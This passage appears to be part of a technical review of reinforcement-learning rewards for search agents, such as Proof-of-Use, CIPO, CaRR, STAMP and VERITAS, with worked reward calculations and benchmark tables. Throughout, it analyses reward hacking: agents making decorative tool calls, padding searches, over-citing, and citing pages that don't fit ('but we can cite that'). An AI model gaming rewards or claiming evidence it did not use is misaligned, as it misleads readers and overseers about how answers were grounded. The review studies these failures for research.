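This is positive only if p > 1/(1 + c). The best precision they observed was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Cost of a missed claim | Precision needed | Gain per flag at a precision of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, the same as a false alarm | 0.50 | 0.45 × 2 − 1 = −0.10 |
| c = 5, five times a false alarm | 0.17 | 0.45 × 6 − 1 = 1.70 |

If both errors are equally bad, flagging does more harm than good on all six models. If missing a claim is five times as bad as wrongly flagging one, the same detector is clearly worth using on Qwen2.5-14B, where it reduced the total weighted error by up to 46% when it flagged 35% of claims.

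Flagging every claim would achieve some of that reduction without a detector. The calculation for Qwen2.5-14B leaves out answers that mentioned a conflict, so one in five of the remaining claims came from memory. With no flags, the average penalty per claim is 0.2 × 5, or 1. Flagging every claim would make it 0.8, since four fifths of the flags would be false alarms, and so reduce the penalty by 20%. At c = 3, the detector reduced the penalty by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 3% on Llama-3.1-8B and not at all on the other three models.

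A value of c above 1 seems reasonable, because a missed claim leaves the reader with a misleading citation, while a false alarm only prompts them to check a sound one. In medicine the difference in harm could be large. But the formula treats all claims from memory as equally harmful, and the detector mainly responds to facts the model can state without the retrieved passages. Many of its warnings would be about facts that are correct and properly cited, and readers who kept finding nothing wrong would probably start to ignore them.

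## The Proof-of-Use training method

Training might change how a model answers, whereas a detector can only warn readers about an answer already written. Ma and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and the phone maker OPPO, designed Proof-of-Use to stop tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns its reward with well-formed searches that don't affect its reasoning. After every tool call, the agent must state whether the result helped and which parts it relies on. Training then rewards the agent based on those statements and its final answer.

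### Verdicts and identifiers

The agent has up to four tools. One searches the web and returns pages, each with a title, address and short excerpt. The other three return paragraphs: one extracts relevant text from a web page, another searches a fixed collection of documents, and the third summarises entries from a knowledge graph (a database of facts about how things are related). The program around the agent gives each returned page or paragraph its own identifier, so the agent can cite results from any tool in the same way.

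Proof-of-Use adds one requirement to a search agent's usual cycle of reasoning and tool calls. From the second step onwards, once a tool has returned a result, the agent must begin each block of reasoning with "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the last result was helpful. It must then list the identifiers of the evidence it relies on, or write "null" if there is none.

The agent writes the identifiers before its reasoning, so they can influence that reasoning, as in systems that select their evidence before writing. The identifiers also give people a record to audit. But the agent may still pick passages that agree with its existing knowledge.

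### The citation reward

At each step after the first, the program checks whether

- the verdict and identifiers are in the required format,
- they are consistent, meaning that "yes" comes with at least one identifier and "no" comes with "null", and
- every identifier belongs to an item that the tool returned.

The step scores +1 if it passes all three checks and −1 otherwise. For a run with T reasoning steps, the citation reward is the average over the steps that have a verdict:

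R_cite = (sum of the scores for steps 2 to T) / (T − 1)

If the agent answers at once without calling a tool, T is 1 and the reward is 0.

None of these checks involves reading a passage, so a "yes" that cites an irrelevant item passes, as does a "no" about a useful one. The reward mainly deters invented identifiers and trains the agent to produce output that the later rewards can use. It also encourages unnecessary tool calls, because a run with valid verdicts scores 1 and a run with no calls scores 0.

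### The evidence-sensitivity reward

The second reward tests whether the verdict depends on the returned text. The program picks a step that passed the checks, alters the tool's result and measures the change in the probability of "yes". If q is the probability with the real result and q′ the probability with the altered one, then

R_pt = q − q′ if the agent wrote "yes"

R_pt = q′ − q if the agent wrote "no"

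For a "yes", the program replaces the text of the cited items with snippets about unrelated topics, which should make "yes" less likely. For a "no", it replaces one randomly chosen item with a tempting passage, which should make "yes" more likely. The language model Qwen3-8B writes this passage, which is meant to be relevant to the query but need not be true. If the probability of "yes" moves in the opposite direction from the one expected, the reward is negative.

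The number of steps tested in each run is

B = min(T − 1, B_max, number of steps that passed the checks)

Ma and colleagues set B_max to 1 in their main experiments. With more than one test, the program averages the results.

The test takes little computation because the program reuses its stored calculations for everything before the tool's result and reruns the model only as far as the verdict. Because the rerun stops there, the test can't show whether the rest of the reasoning or the final answer would have changed. This is the main way the reward falls short of its purpose, since a verdict can depend on the tool's result even when the answer doesn't.

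Unrelated snippets also make the test easy. If the question is about the Beatles, a model can reject a paragraph about tractor maintenance just by checking for familiar names. The test therefore measures sensitivity to relevance rather than to factual accuracy. A harder test would change one fact in a relevant passage, but "yes" would still be a reasonable verdict, so the effect would appear only in the answer.

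A separate concern is that the reward for tempting passages may teach agents to be credulous. Suppose an agent wants to know when the first iPhone came out, gets useless results, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.05. The program then inserts a passage with the date 1967. An agent that accepts the passage might raise the probability to 0.85 and receive a reward of 0.80, while an agent that recognises the date as impossible would stay at 0.05 and receive no reward. The risk is hard to estimate, since many of the passages are probably accurate, and an agent could call a passage helpful and still reject its date. None of the experiments tests whether the trained agent is easier to mislead.

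The reward also favours citing too much. Suppose two of five results contain the necessary fact and the agent cites one of them. After the program replaces that one, the other still contains the fact, so "yes" stays likely. If the agent cites all five, the program replaces all five and the probability of "yes" falls much further. The citation reward doesn't penalise the three irrelevant identifiers. Chuang and colleagues had to correct a similar preference for long citations in SelfCite, but the Proof-of-Use formulas contain no such correction.

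### Answer support and correctness

The third reward combines two scores for the final answer. The support score, R_ans, is the Ragas faithfulness score (the share of supported statements, not a measure of use), calculated from the items the agent cited. It is 0 if the agent called no tool or if no step passed the citation checks. The correctness score, R_anc, comes from a judge model that compares the answer with a reference answer. The combined score is

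R_a = α R_ans + (1 − α) R_anc

The weight α starts high and falls as the agent improves. Ma and colleagues argue that correct answers are too rare early in training to guide the agent, whereas support can give it credit for partial progress. For each batch s, the program calculates the average correctness ĉ_s, smooths it over time, and sets the weight accordingly:

c̄_s = β c̄_{s−1} + (1 − β) ĉ_s

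α_s = σ(κ(τ − c̄_s))

The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The threshold τ is the level of correctness at which the two scores count equally, κ controls how sharply the weight changes around it, and β controls the smoothing. Ma and colleagues don't give values for τ, κ or β. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for instance, α would be 0.88 at an average correctness of 0.3 and 0.12 at 0.7.

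Support may provide less partial credit than this argument implies. The answers to the training questions are mostly short, such as a name or a date. If an answer makes only one statement, the share of supported statements is either 0 or 1. The schedule also gives support the least weight at the end of training, when the agent's final behavior is taking shape.

The total reward is

R = (R_cite + R_pt + R_a) / 3

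if the whole run has a valid format, and −1 otherwise.

### One run, scored

Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the agent takes four steps:

1. It plans its research and searches for the album.
2. It writes "yes", cites an item that gives the release date, and searches for Harrison's birth date.
3. It writes "yes" but cites an identifier that the search didn't return, and then opens a biography.
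4. It writes "yes", cites a paragraph that gives his birth date, and answers.

Only the last three steps have verdicts, and two of those pass the checks. The program tests the second step by replacing the cited item with unrelated text, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.35. The answer is correct and makes five statements, four of which follow from the cited items. Training is at an early stage, so α is 0.88.

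| Reward | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | (1 − 1 + 1) / 3 | 0.33 |
| Evidence sensitivity | 0.90 − 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Answer | 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 1 | 0.82 |
| **Total** | (0.33 + 0.55 + 0.82) / 3 | **0.57** |

The invalid identifier lowered the agent's total by 0.22. A wrong answer would have lowered it by only 0.04 at this stage, but by 0.29 once α had fallen to 0.12.

If the agent had known Harrison's age from the start and written the answer from memory after the same searches and verdicts, it would still have scored 0.57. If it had answered from memory without searching, it would have scored about 0.04, assuming the sensitivity reward is 0 when there is nothing to test. An agent that knows the answer therefore scores far higher by adding searches it doesn't need.

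Proof-of-Use makes tool-call hacking harder because the agent has to find relevant material and tell it apart from irrelevant material to score well. But the formulas don't require the answer to come from the relevant material.

### Initial fine-tuning

The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, doesn't follow the protocol by default, so Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example runs. They used GPT-5 to generate the reasoning, then rewrote it in the required format with simulated results from all four tools. They kept a run only if it had 3 to 10 steps and every step passed the citation checks.

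The paper describes the resulting examples as "well-grounded", but the filter checks only that the identifiers exist and the format is right. GPT-5 probably knew many of the answers already, so some examples may show it answering from memory and citing passages that agree. The later training is meant to remove this habit.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The reinforcement learning stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward of 0.57 means little in isolation, because it could be good for a hard question and poor for an easy one. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward. GRPO saves that expense by having the model attempt each question several times and comparing the attempts. The advantage of attempt i is

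A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a group's rewards average 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the Harrison run has an advantage of 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, and training makes its text more likely. If the average is 0.67 with the same standard deviation, the run's advantage is −0.5, and training makes the same text less likely.

GRPO then adjusts the model to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts:

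min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A] − δ × KL

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the attempt. Clipping limits how much one round of training can change the model. If ε is 0.2 and A is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. The last term, weighted by δ, penalizes the KL divergence between the current model and a fixed reference copy.

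Much of the text in a search agent's run comes from the search engine. Jin and colleagues exclude that text from the training calculation so that the model doesn't learn to imitate search results. In a comparison using PPO, Search-R1's average accuracy was 43.1% with this exclusion and 34.3% without it.

The Proof-of-Use formulas combine all the scores for a run into one number, and basic GRPO then gives every token the agent wrote the same advantage. If the Harrison run scores above its group's average, training reinforces the invalid identifier along with everything else. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each step separately, which seems a better match for a method that checks citations step by step.

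Any reward that all the attempts share also cancels out. After fine-tuning on correctly formatted examples, the agent may often produce eight attempts with perfect citation scores, and the citation reward then has no effect. Small remaining differences can still matter, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the attempts score alike. In Proof-of-Use, the sensitivity score of one randomly chosen step could determine which attempts are favoured.

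*OR Else* (2026) notes that the comparison's effectiveness also depends on the number of attempts and how varied their rewards are. Ma and colleagues used eight attempts per question, compared with 64 for DeepSeekMath.

Another limitation is that training doesn't directly teach the agent to change its verdict when the text changes. GRPO changes the probability of text that the agent wrote during its attempts, but the agent wrote nothing in response to the altered results, which the program uses only for measurement. Training can reinforce "yes" after a relevant passage and "no" after an irrelevant one, so any tendency to change the verdict when the text changes has to come from generalisation.

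### Accuracy on seven question sets

Ma and colleagues trained the agent on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require facts from several documents. They then tested it on 512 questions from each of six sets and all 125 from a seventh, Bamboogle, 3,197 in all. The agent could take up to ten steps, with five results per tool call. They scored each answer with F1, which here measures how many words it shares with the reference answer, and a judge model assessed whether it was correct.

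The main baselines were Search-R1 and DeepResearcher. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model to search and browse the live web. Their reward was −1 for a badly formatted run and the F1 score otherwise. Ma and colleagues also trained their own version, DeepResearcher+, with the same tools as Proof-of-Use. Each cell below gives the F1 score, then the percentage of answers the judge accepted.

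| Question set | Search-R1 (base) | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | **55.9** / 63.0 | 52.8 / 64.3 | 50.3 / 61.7 | 54.9 / **67.2** |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.6 / 47.9 | 59.7 / 66.6 | 61.2 / 67.4 | **68.3** / **78.0** |
| Natural Questions | 45.4 / 60.0 | 39.6 / 61.9 | 37.9 / 58.7 | **45.5** / **67.2** |
| TriviaQA | 71.9 / 76.2 | **78.4** / 85.0 | 76.0 / 82.1 | 77.6 / **89.6** |
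| MuSiQue | 26.7 / 27.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 23.0 / 26.5 | **29.0** / **34.1** |
| Bamboogle | 56.5 / 57.6 | **71.0** / 72.8 | 68.9 / 70.4 | 69.5 / **74.6** |
| PopQA | 43.2 / 47.0 | 48.5 / 52.7 | 51.1 / 54.5 | **55.7** / **61.2** |

Proof-of-Use has the highest judge score on all seven sets. Its average is 67.4, compared with 61.8 for DeepResearcher and 54.2 for Search-R1. Its F1 score is second-highest on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle, and it leads by only 0.1 on Natural Questions. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they say that both measures clearly improve on every set outside the training data.

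Each system tends to do best on the kind of score used to train it. Proof-of-Use was trained on a judge model's verdicts, DeepResearcher on F1, and Search-R1 on exact matches with the reference. This could explain why Proof-of-Use leads by more on the judge's scores. The judge's verdict is arguably the better measure, since a correct answer worded differently from the reference gets a low F1 score. But an agent trained on a judge's verdicts may also learn to fit that judge's biases, and Ma and colleagues appear to have used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation.

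With 512 questions per set, chance could easily produce a gap of 5 or 6 points between two systems. The 11.4-point lead over DeepResearcher on 2WikiMultihopQA is well beyond that, but the 2.9-point lead on HotpotQA is not, and the 1.8-point lead on Bamboogle amounts to about two questions. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a lead on all seven sets.

The scores for Search-R1 and DeepResearcher match those that Zheng and colleagues published in April 2025 to the decimal, so Ma and colleagues apparently copied them. Those two systems may therefore have been tested on different questions from Proof-of-Use, and the web has changed since then. DeepResearcher+ is the fairer comparison, and Proof-of-Use beats it on both measures on every set.

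Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the Proof-of-Use agent was also fine-tuned on examples from GPT-5 and DeepResearcher+ apparently was not. The examples alone can't explain the result, since a version with only the initial fine-tuning averaged 41.9 on the judge's scores, far below both systems. But the experiments don't include an agent with the same fine-tuning followed by training on an ordinary reward for format and correctness, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new rewards.

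### Unfamiliar and irrelevant tools

Ma and colleagues also tested the agents on two sets of biomedical questions with a new tool that searches a collection built from PubMed, a database of medical research. In some tests they deliberately added a tool that was useless for the task.

| System | BioASQ | PQArefEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without retrieval | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| Simple RAG | 25.8 | 31.5 |
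| DeepResearcher | 38.9 | 42.1 |
| DeepResearcher, with the useless tool | 31.8 | 37.6 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 37.1 | 42.4 |
| Proof-of-Use | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| Proof-of-Use, with the useless tool | 43.9 | 48.3 |

The useless tool lowered DeepResearcher's scores by 7.1 and 4.5 points but Proof-of-Use's by only 1.7 and 0.4. Ma and colleagues see this robustness as a side effect of training the agent to ground its reasoning in evidence, since the training doesn't explicitly reward the choice of tools. This makes sense, because an agent that has learned to judge results should notice when a tool keeps returning nothing useful.

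However, practice with more tools could have had the same effect. DeepResearcher trained with two tools and Proof-of-Use with more, and there is no result for DeepResearcher+ with the useless tool. Proof-of-Use also had some preparation for the PubMed search, because its fine-tuning examples included simulated calls to a tool that searches a local collection. Adding tools didn't always hurt an agent trained on ordinary rewards. Ma and colleagues describe DeepResearcher+ as consistently worse than DeepResearcher in these tests, but DeepResearcher+ scored slightly higher on PQArefEval.

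### Tool-distribution entropy

The main evidence for tool-call hacking in the baseline is its choice of tools. Ma and colleagues measure how evenly an agent spreads its calls with

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. DeepResearcher's value fell steadily during training. The value for Proof-of-Use varied widely at first and then settled at an intermediate level.

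By the end of training, DeepResearcher+ sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browsing tool. If the remaining 2.2% went to a single third tool, H is about 0.22. Ma and colleagues call this a collapse and attribute it to the reward. Once one tool reliably leads to some reward, training reinforces its use, and the agent has little incentive to try the others.

The agent ended up with a poor research strategy, because the search tool returns only short excerpts and the agent rarely opened a page to read more. But entropy measures which tools an agent calls, not whether it uses what they return. The more even pattern of tool calls in Proof-of-Use might also have begun before the new rewards applied, with GPT-5's examples, which covered all four tools.

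There is also some reason to doubt that DeepResearcher's original training taught it to ignore its search results. Zheng and colleagues had the untrained model answer each candidate question ten times without search, and discarded the question if any answer was right. On the remaining questions, an agent that ignored its search results would usually have been wrong and received little reward. It could still have relied on memory for parts of some questions, since the model may know some of the facts that a question with several parts requires. In one of their examples, the agent found the answer with its first call and kept searching to confirm it, so its tool use there doesn't look decorative.

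### What happens without each reward

Ma and colleagues compared training runs with different combinations of rewards:

- Testing two steps per run for evidence sensitivity, instead of one, made training more stable and led to better final performance.
- Replacing the changing mix of support and correctness with a fixed average slowed early progress and lowered the final level.
- Removing the support score made training very unstable, with frequent collapses in the later stages.

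A chart of these runs also includes one without the sensitivity reward, but the researchers don't discuss its result. Instead, they cite the benefit of testing two steps as evidence that the reward makes the agent rely on its sources. A more modest explanation is that averaging two random tests gives a less noisy score than using one.

The collapses without the support score may also have little to do with evidence. Jin and colleagues found that Search-R1's reward collapsed too after many steps of training with GRPO, while training with PPO remained stable. The support score may help mainly by giving GRPO more varied rewards to compare. That would still be useful, but the comparisons between training runs measure how well training went and don't show how much the answers depended on the retrieved text.

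### Whether the agent uses its evidence

Accuracy gives some indirect evidence that a model uses its search results. Zheng and colleagues found that the base model answered 15.0% of PopQA questions correctly from memory alone. Proof-of-Use reached 61.2%, and most of the difference must come from the search results. But DeepResearcher reached 52.7%, so by the same reasoning it also uses its search results extensively.

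Accuracy is also weak evidence that any particular answer relied on retrieval. On TriviaQA, the base model answered 48.2% of questions correctly without retrieval, so more than half of the answers that Proof-of-Use got right could have come from memory. Jin and colleagues trained a version of the same model by reinforcement learning without search, and it gave exact matches for 53.9% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 63.8% for Search-R1.

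Ma and colleagues report one direct test, in which they kept the structure of a tool's response but replaced its text with the word "content". In its next step, DeepResearcher generated a statement that it had found the information and would now check something else. The Proof-of-Use agent output "no" and "null", along with a statement that it would try another tool. Ma and colleagues say they saw this contrast consistently across questions and steps, but they print only one step from each agent and give no count.

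Even a high count would be limited evidence, because a response with no information is the easiest kind to recognise. Proof-of-Use also gives the agent a fixed place to report a useless result, and training rewarded the agent for using it correctly. Passing this test shows that the agent can notice when evidence is missing, but not that it relies on evidence that is present.

The paper does not report how often Proof-of-Use or any baseline gives faithful answers. The omission is surprising because Ma and colleagues' own description of tool-call hacking suggests a way to measure this. They could change the returned text in a meaningful way and count how often the reasoning and answer stay the same. Abbas and colleagues' substitution test does almost exactly this for answers written from a fixed set of passages. The Proof-of-Use software already alters tool results to score the verdicts, so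 letting the agent continue to a final answer would take little extra work.

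## Other training rewards for using evidence

Proof-of-Use tests whether an agent's verdict on a search result depends on that result, but it doesn't test the rest of the agent's reasoning. Other developers reward different signs that an agent is using evidence. Some measure how much a search result influences the agent's next step. Others check whether the cited documents support each fact in a chain, or whether the reasoning agrees with the retrieved text. All of them also reward correct answers, but Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that training for correct answers alone makes citations more faithful.

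### Influence on the next step

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, describe a method called CIPO. After each search, the agent writes some reasoning and usually a new query. Once the run is over, the program calculates the probability of that text twice, first as normal and then with the latest search result masked. A masked result stays in place, but the model can't draw on it when predicting the scored tokens. If the scored text has m tokens,

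score = (1/m) × [log p(text | earlier steps, latest result) − log p(text | earlier steps, latest result masked)]

Suppose the latest result gives the release date of George Harrison's first solo album, and the agent's next words are "released in November 1968". Treating each word as one token:

| Token | Probability with the result | Probability with the result masked | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
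| released | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| November | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 1968 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| **Average** | | | **0.82** |

If the model already knew the date, it might give "November" a probability of 0.80 and "1968" a probability of 0.90 with the result masked. The score would then be only 0.03, even if the model had read the date in the search result. Earlier results also stay visible, so a second page giving the same date would score close to 0. As with deletion, a low score is poor evidence that the model ignored the result.

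CIPO compares 16 attempts at each question, as GRPO does, but gives each step its own advantage. It standardises the influence scores and the outcome rewards separately, then adds up the step's own score, the scores of all later steps and the outcome reward to get that step's advantage. If an attempt has three influence scores that are each one standard deviation above average, and a wrong answer puts its outcome reward one standard deviation below average, its first step has an advantage of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Training would therefore reinforce that step despite the wrong answer.

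The published formulas also assign credit oddly. The score for reasoning that depends on a search result goes to the step that wrote the query and the steps before it, but not to the reasoning itself. The final step, in which the agent reasons to an answer, receives only the outcome reward. The released code may handle this differently.

On seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CIPO had an average F1 of 0.504. The next-best method, IGPO, which rewards progress towards the correct answer, scored 0.457. CIPO was best on five of the seven sets. The extra scoring pass lengthened each training step by 4.6% for this model and 9.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one, but it adds no computation after training.

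Guo and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 read the agents' runs and classify each as driven mainly by the retrieved evidence or by the model's prior knowledge. It classified 41.9% of CIPO's runs as evidence-driven, compared with 29.9% of IGPO's. Among runs with correct answers, the figures were 70.2% and 59.4%. This check is more independent than most because GPT-5.5 was not used to compute the reward. But GPT-5.5 saw only the text of each run, and an agent that already knows an answer can still write that it came from a document. Even by this measure, CIPO's agent relied mainly on prior knowledge in more than half of its runs.

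The most informative experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter model with each reward separately and then with both:

| Reward | Runs using supporting evidence | Runs using irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Influence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

An agent rewarded only for influence used more evidence of every kind, including irrelevant evidence. This is expected because the formula treats relevant and irrelevant text alike. An agent can raise its score by repeating whatever the search returned, as long as the words would have been hard to predict without the search results. The outcome reward counteracts this because following irrelevant text tends to produce wrong answers.

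The improvement in F1 from the influence reward alone is less certain. The "correct answer only" row has the same scores on every question set as those listed for Search-R1, an older agent. When Guo and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary GRPO, it averaged 0.429, nearly the same as the score for influence alone. The influence reward may therefore improve accuracy only in combination with the outcome reward.

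They also varied what the program masked when training the 3-billion-parameter model, keeping the outcome reward throughout. Masking only irrelevant passages, which rewards the agent for depending on them, raised the use of irrelevant evidence to 45.3% and lowered F1 to 0.345. Masking only supporting passages gave an F1 of 0.448. Masking the whole result gave a slightly higher F1 of 0.456 and doesn't require labeling the passages.

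### Chains of cited facts

Training questions for deep research agents often consist of a long series of clues. One began with an organisation that raises money for three health bodies, led through a Canadian city, its bus station and a major highway, and ended by asking who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent trained with an outcome-only reward correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission", but it had used only the last few clues and still thought the city, which was Kingston, might be Ottawa. It received the same reward as if it had worked out every clue.

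This example comes from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*. Their scoring system, CaRR, rewards the agent for each clue it resolves and supports with a citation. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. After each run, the program scores the final response in three steps:

1. A judge model looks for the name that the response gives for each placeholder. A fact with a missing name doesn't count.
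2. The judge reads what the agent retrieved from the cited pages and keeps the facts that this text supports.
3. The program links facts that share a name and keeps those connected to the final answer, either directly or through other facts.

The rubric score is the number of remaining facts divided by the total. The training algorithm, C-GRPO, is GRPO with the reward

R = (1 − α)O + αOS

where O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, S is the rubric score divided by the highest one in the group, and α is 0.3. Suppose a question has ten facts. The agent names everything in eight of them, its citations support six, and five connect to the answer, for a rubric score of 0.5. If the best attempt scored 0.8, S is 0.625 and the reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.89. A correct answer with no citations earns 0.70, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent supports it.

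With a 30-billion-parameter model and a long context limit, C-GRPO scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, compared with 18.9% for outcome-only GRPO. Across four benchmarks, C-GRPO led by an average of 6.0 points at the long limit and 2.6 points at the shorter limit used in training. The lead is probably larger at the long limit because C-GRPO's agent made more tool calls as training went on, while the outcome-only agent made fewer.

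Zhang and colleagues also counted connected facts on BrowseComp questions that all the agents had solved. Of the 10.1 facts these questions contained on average, the C-GRPO agent supported and connected 5.2, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-only agent and 4.5 for the model before reinforcement learning. Outcome-only training seems to have reduced the number of facts the model supported and connected. But C-GRPO rewards this same measure, so the measure can't independently confirm that C-GRPO's agent became more faithful. Even after C-GRPO training, about half of the facts behind a correct answer lacked a complete chain of citations.

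Without the connection check, if one of the facts is that an activist was born in a certain village, an agent could name any activist and cite a page about her birthplace. When the researchers removed the check from training, a 4-billion-parameter agent learned tricks like this, and its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Giving the rubric reward to wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered the score to 13.3%, below the 14.1% the model scored before reinforcement learning.

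None of these checks prevents an agent from settling on an answer early and then looking for pages that fit. In another example, a BrowseComp question described a spy who blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The C-GRPO agent found a page about a spy whom an old acquaintance had recognised in Shanghai. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning and continued, "but we can cite that". The final answer was correct, and checking the other clues was still better research than stopping at the last one, but collecting citations to complete a list is close to post-rationalization.

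### Credit for finding a document

Like basic GRPO, C-GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage, even a wasted search. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *STAMP* that 83.5% of steps in correct runs produced none of the evidence the question called for, while 7.0% of steps in incorrect runs did produce some.

Their method, STAMP, uses citations to decide which steps deserve more credit. Each training question comes with a graph of the names the agent must find and the relations between them. GPT-5.1 checks which cited documents support each name and relation. Every supported name or relation is worth 0.03, which the program divides equally among the supporting documents. It then gives each document's share to the step where that document's web address first appeared, up to 0.10 per step.

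STAMP leaves the run's reward alone and changes only the advantage A at each step:

adjusted advantage = A × (1 + credit) if A is positive

adjusted advantage = A × (1 − credit) if A is negative

Suppose a search finds a document that supports one name and one relation, which earns a credit of 0.06. That step gets 0.53 in a run with an advantage of 0.50, and −0.47 in a run with an advantage of −0.50. A useful search in a failed run therefore receives a slightly smaller penalty, but no amount of evidence can turn that penalty into a reward.

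STAMP improved accuracy on three benchmarks when added to outcome-only GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart, and from 70% to 73% on xbench-DS, which has only 100 questions.

These gains are surprisingly large, since the adjustment never exceeds 10% and applies to about one step in nine. When Xu and colleagues halved the limit per step to 0.05, accuracy on the first two benchmarks fell to 17.9% and 29.1%, worse than with no adjustment. There is no obvious reason why halving a helpful adjustment would make it harmful. Chance differences between training runs could explain the drop, and could also explain some of the reported gain, since the tables give only one score per setting.

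STAMP rewards finding evidence more directly than using it. It credits the search that listed a document, even if the agent opened the document much later. Xu and colleagues chose this because they consider writing a good query the hardest part of the task. They found that agents answered correctly in 69.1% of runs that established at least one of the required relations and in 18.0% of runs that found no target evidence. This is consistent with evidence leading to correct answers, but differences in question difficulty would produce the same pattern.

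### Agreement between evidence, reasoning and answer

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward agents for reasoning that fits together, using a method called VERITAS. They examine three links in a run:

- whether each query follows from the reasoning before it,
- whether the reasoning after a search reflects what the search returned, and
- whether the last block of reasoning supports the final answer.

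They call all three "faithfulness", but the checks compare pieces of text and do not test whether one caused another. An agent that remembers a fact, retrieves it and then describes what it retrieved would pass them.

In these checks of Search-R1 on HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 82% of queries followed from the reasoning, but only 56% of the reasoning after searches properly reflected the results. Another version of Search-R1, also rewarded for correct formatting during training, was just as accurate but scored only 24% on the second check. It often wrote its next query without discussing the results. This makes its reasoning harder to follow, but a model can use a result without writing about it.

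The VERITAS reward is

R = E + 0.05G + 0.02W

where E is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, G scores how well the reasoning reflects the search results, and W records whether the answer's words appear in the last block of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues leave out the link between reasoning and queries because existing agents already do well on it. They train with PPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and search tool as Search-R1.

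Calling a large judge model throughout training would be too slow, so the researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts. The smaller model's verdicts matched those of one researcher on 91 of 100 examples.

The version trained with only E and G got 44.7% of questions right on average across seven sets, compared with 43.1% for Search-R1. Three repeat runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the gain is small but probably real. The score for reasoning that reflects the results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. However, the same model gave this score and provided the reward, and Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess existing agents but not the ones they trained. The agent may therefore partly have learned to produce reasoning that the smaller model scores highly.

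In early experiments, an agent that received the G reward from the start of training scored 76.6% on the judge's measure but answered only 43.3% of questions correctly. The researchers call this reward hacking and avoid it by using only the outcome reward for the first pass through the training data, then phasing in the other rewards over half a pass.

The evidence for hacking is weak, though. An accuracy of 43.3% is about the same as Search-R1's, so the agent's reasoning may have become more faithful without becoming more accurate. Having an independent judge read the runs would help distinguish these explanations.

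W is easier to exploit because an agent can satisfy it by writing its remembered answer at the end of its reasoning and then repeating it.

### A reward for abstaining

When a search fails, an outcome-only reward gives an agent no reason to admit it. A guess from memory might be right, and a refusal earns nothing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, therefore reward an agent for replying that it doesn't have enough information. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the starting reward for abstaining is

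1 − p^γ

where p is the share of attempts in which an ordinary agent answered the question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" setting γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the agent to answer. At γ = 0.2, abstaining on a question with a 10% success rate earns 0.37, while answering earns 0.10 on average. At a success rate of 50%, abstaining earns only 0.13, so answering is clearly better. The two are equal at a success rate of about 25%. The program also lowers the reward for abstaining when agents refuse more often than expected and raises it when they refuse less often.

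A fixed reward of just 0.05 for each refusal taught one agent, which had not first practised on example searches, to refuse 99.9% of questions. An agent that had practised and was trained with the adjustable reward at γ = 0.2 refused 19.2%. Its accuracy across all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%.

This makes the agent's answers more reliable, but the reward for abstaining depends on how hard the question is, not on what the search returned. An agent that abstains on a hard question gets the same reward whether or not its search returned the answer.

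### Citing everything

Rewards based on cited support encourage agents to cite too much, because each extra citation might establish another fact and an irrelevant one usually doesn't lower the reward. At the extreme, an agent could cite every document it retrieved and leave the judge to find the useful ones. The CIPO score doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on citations.

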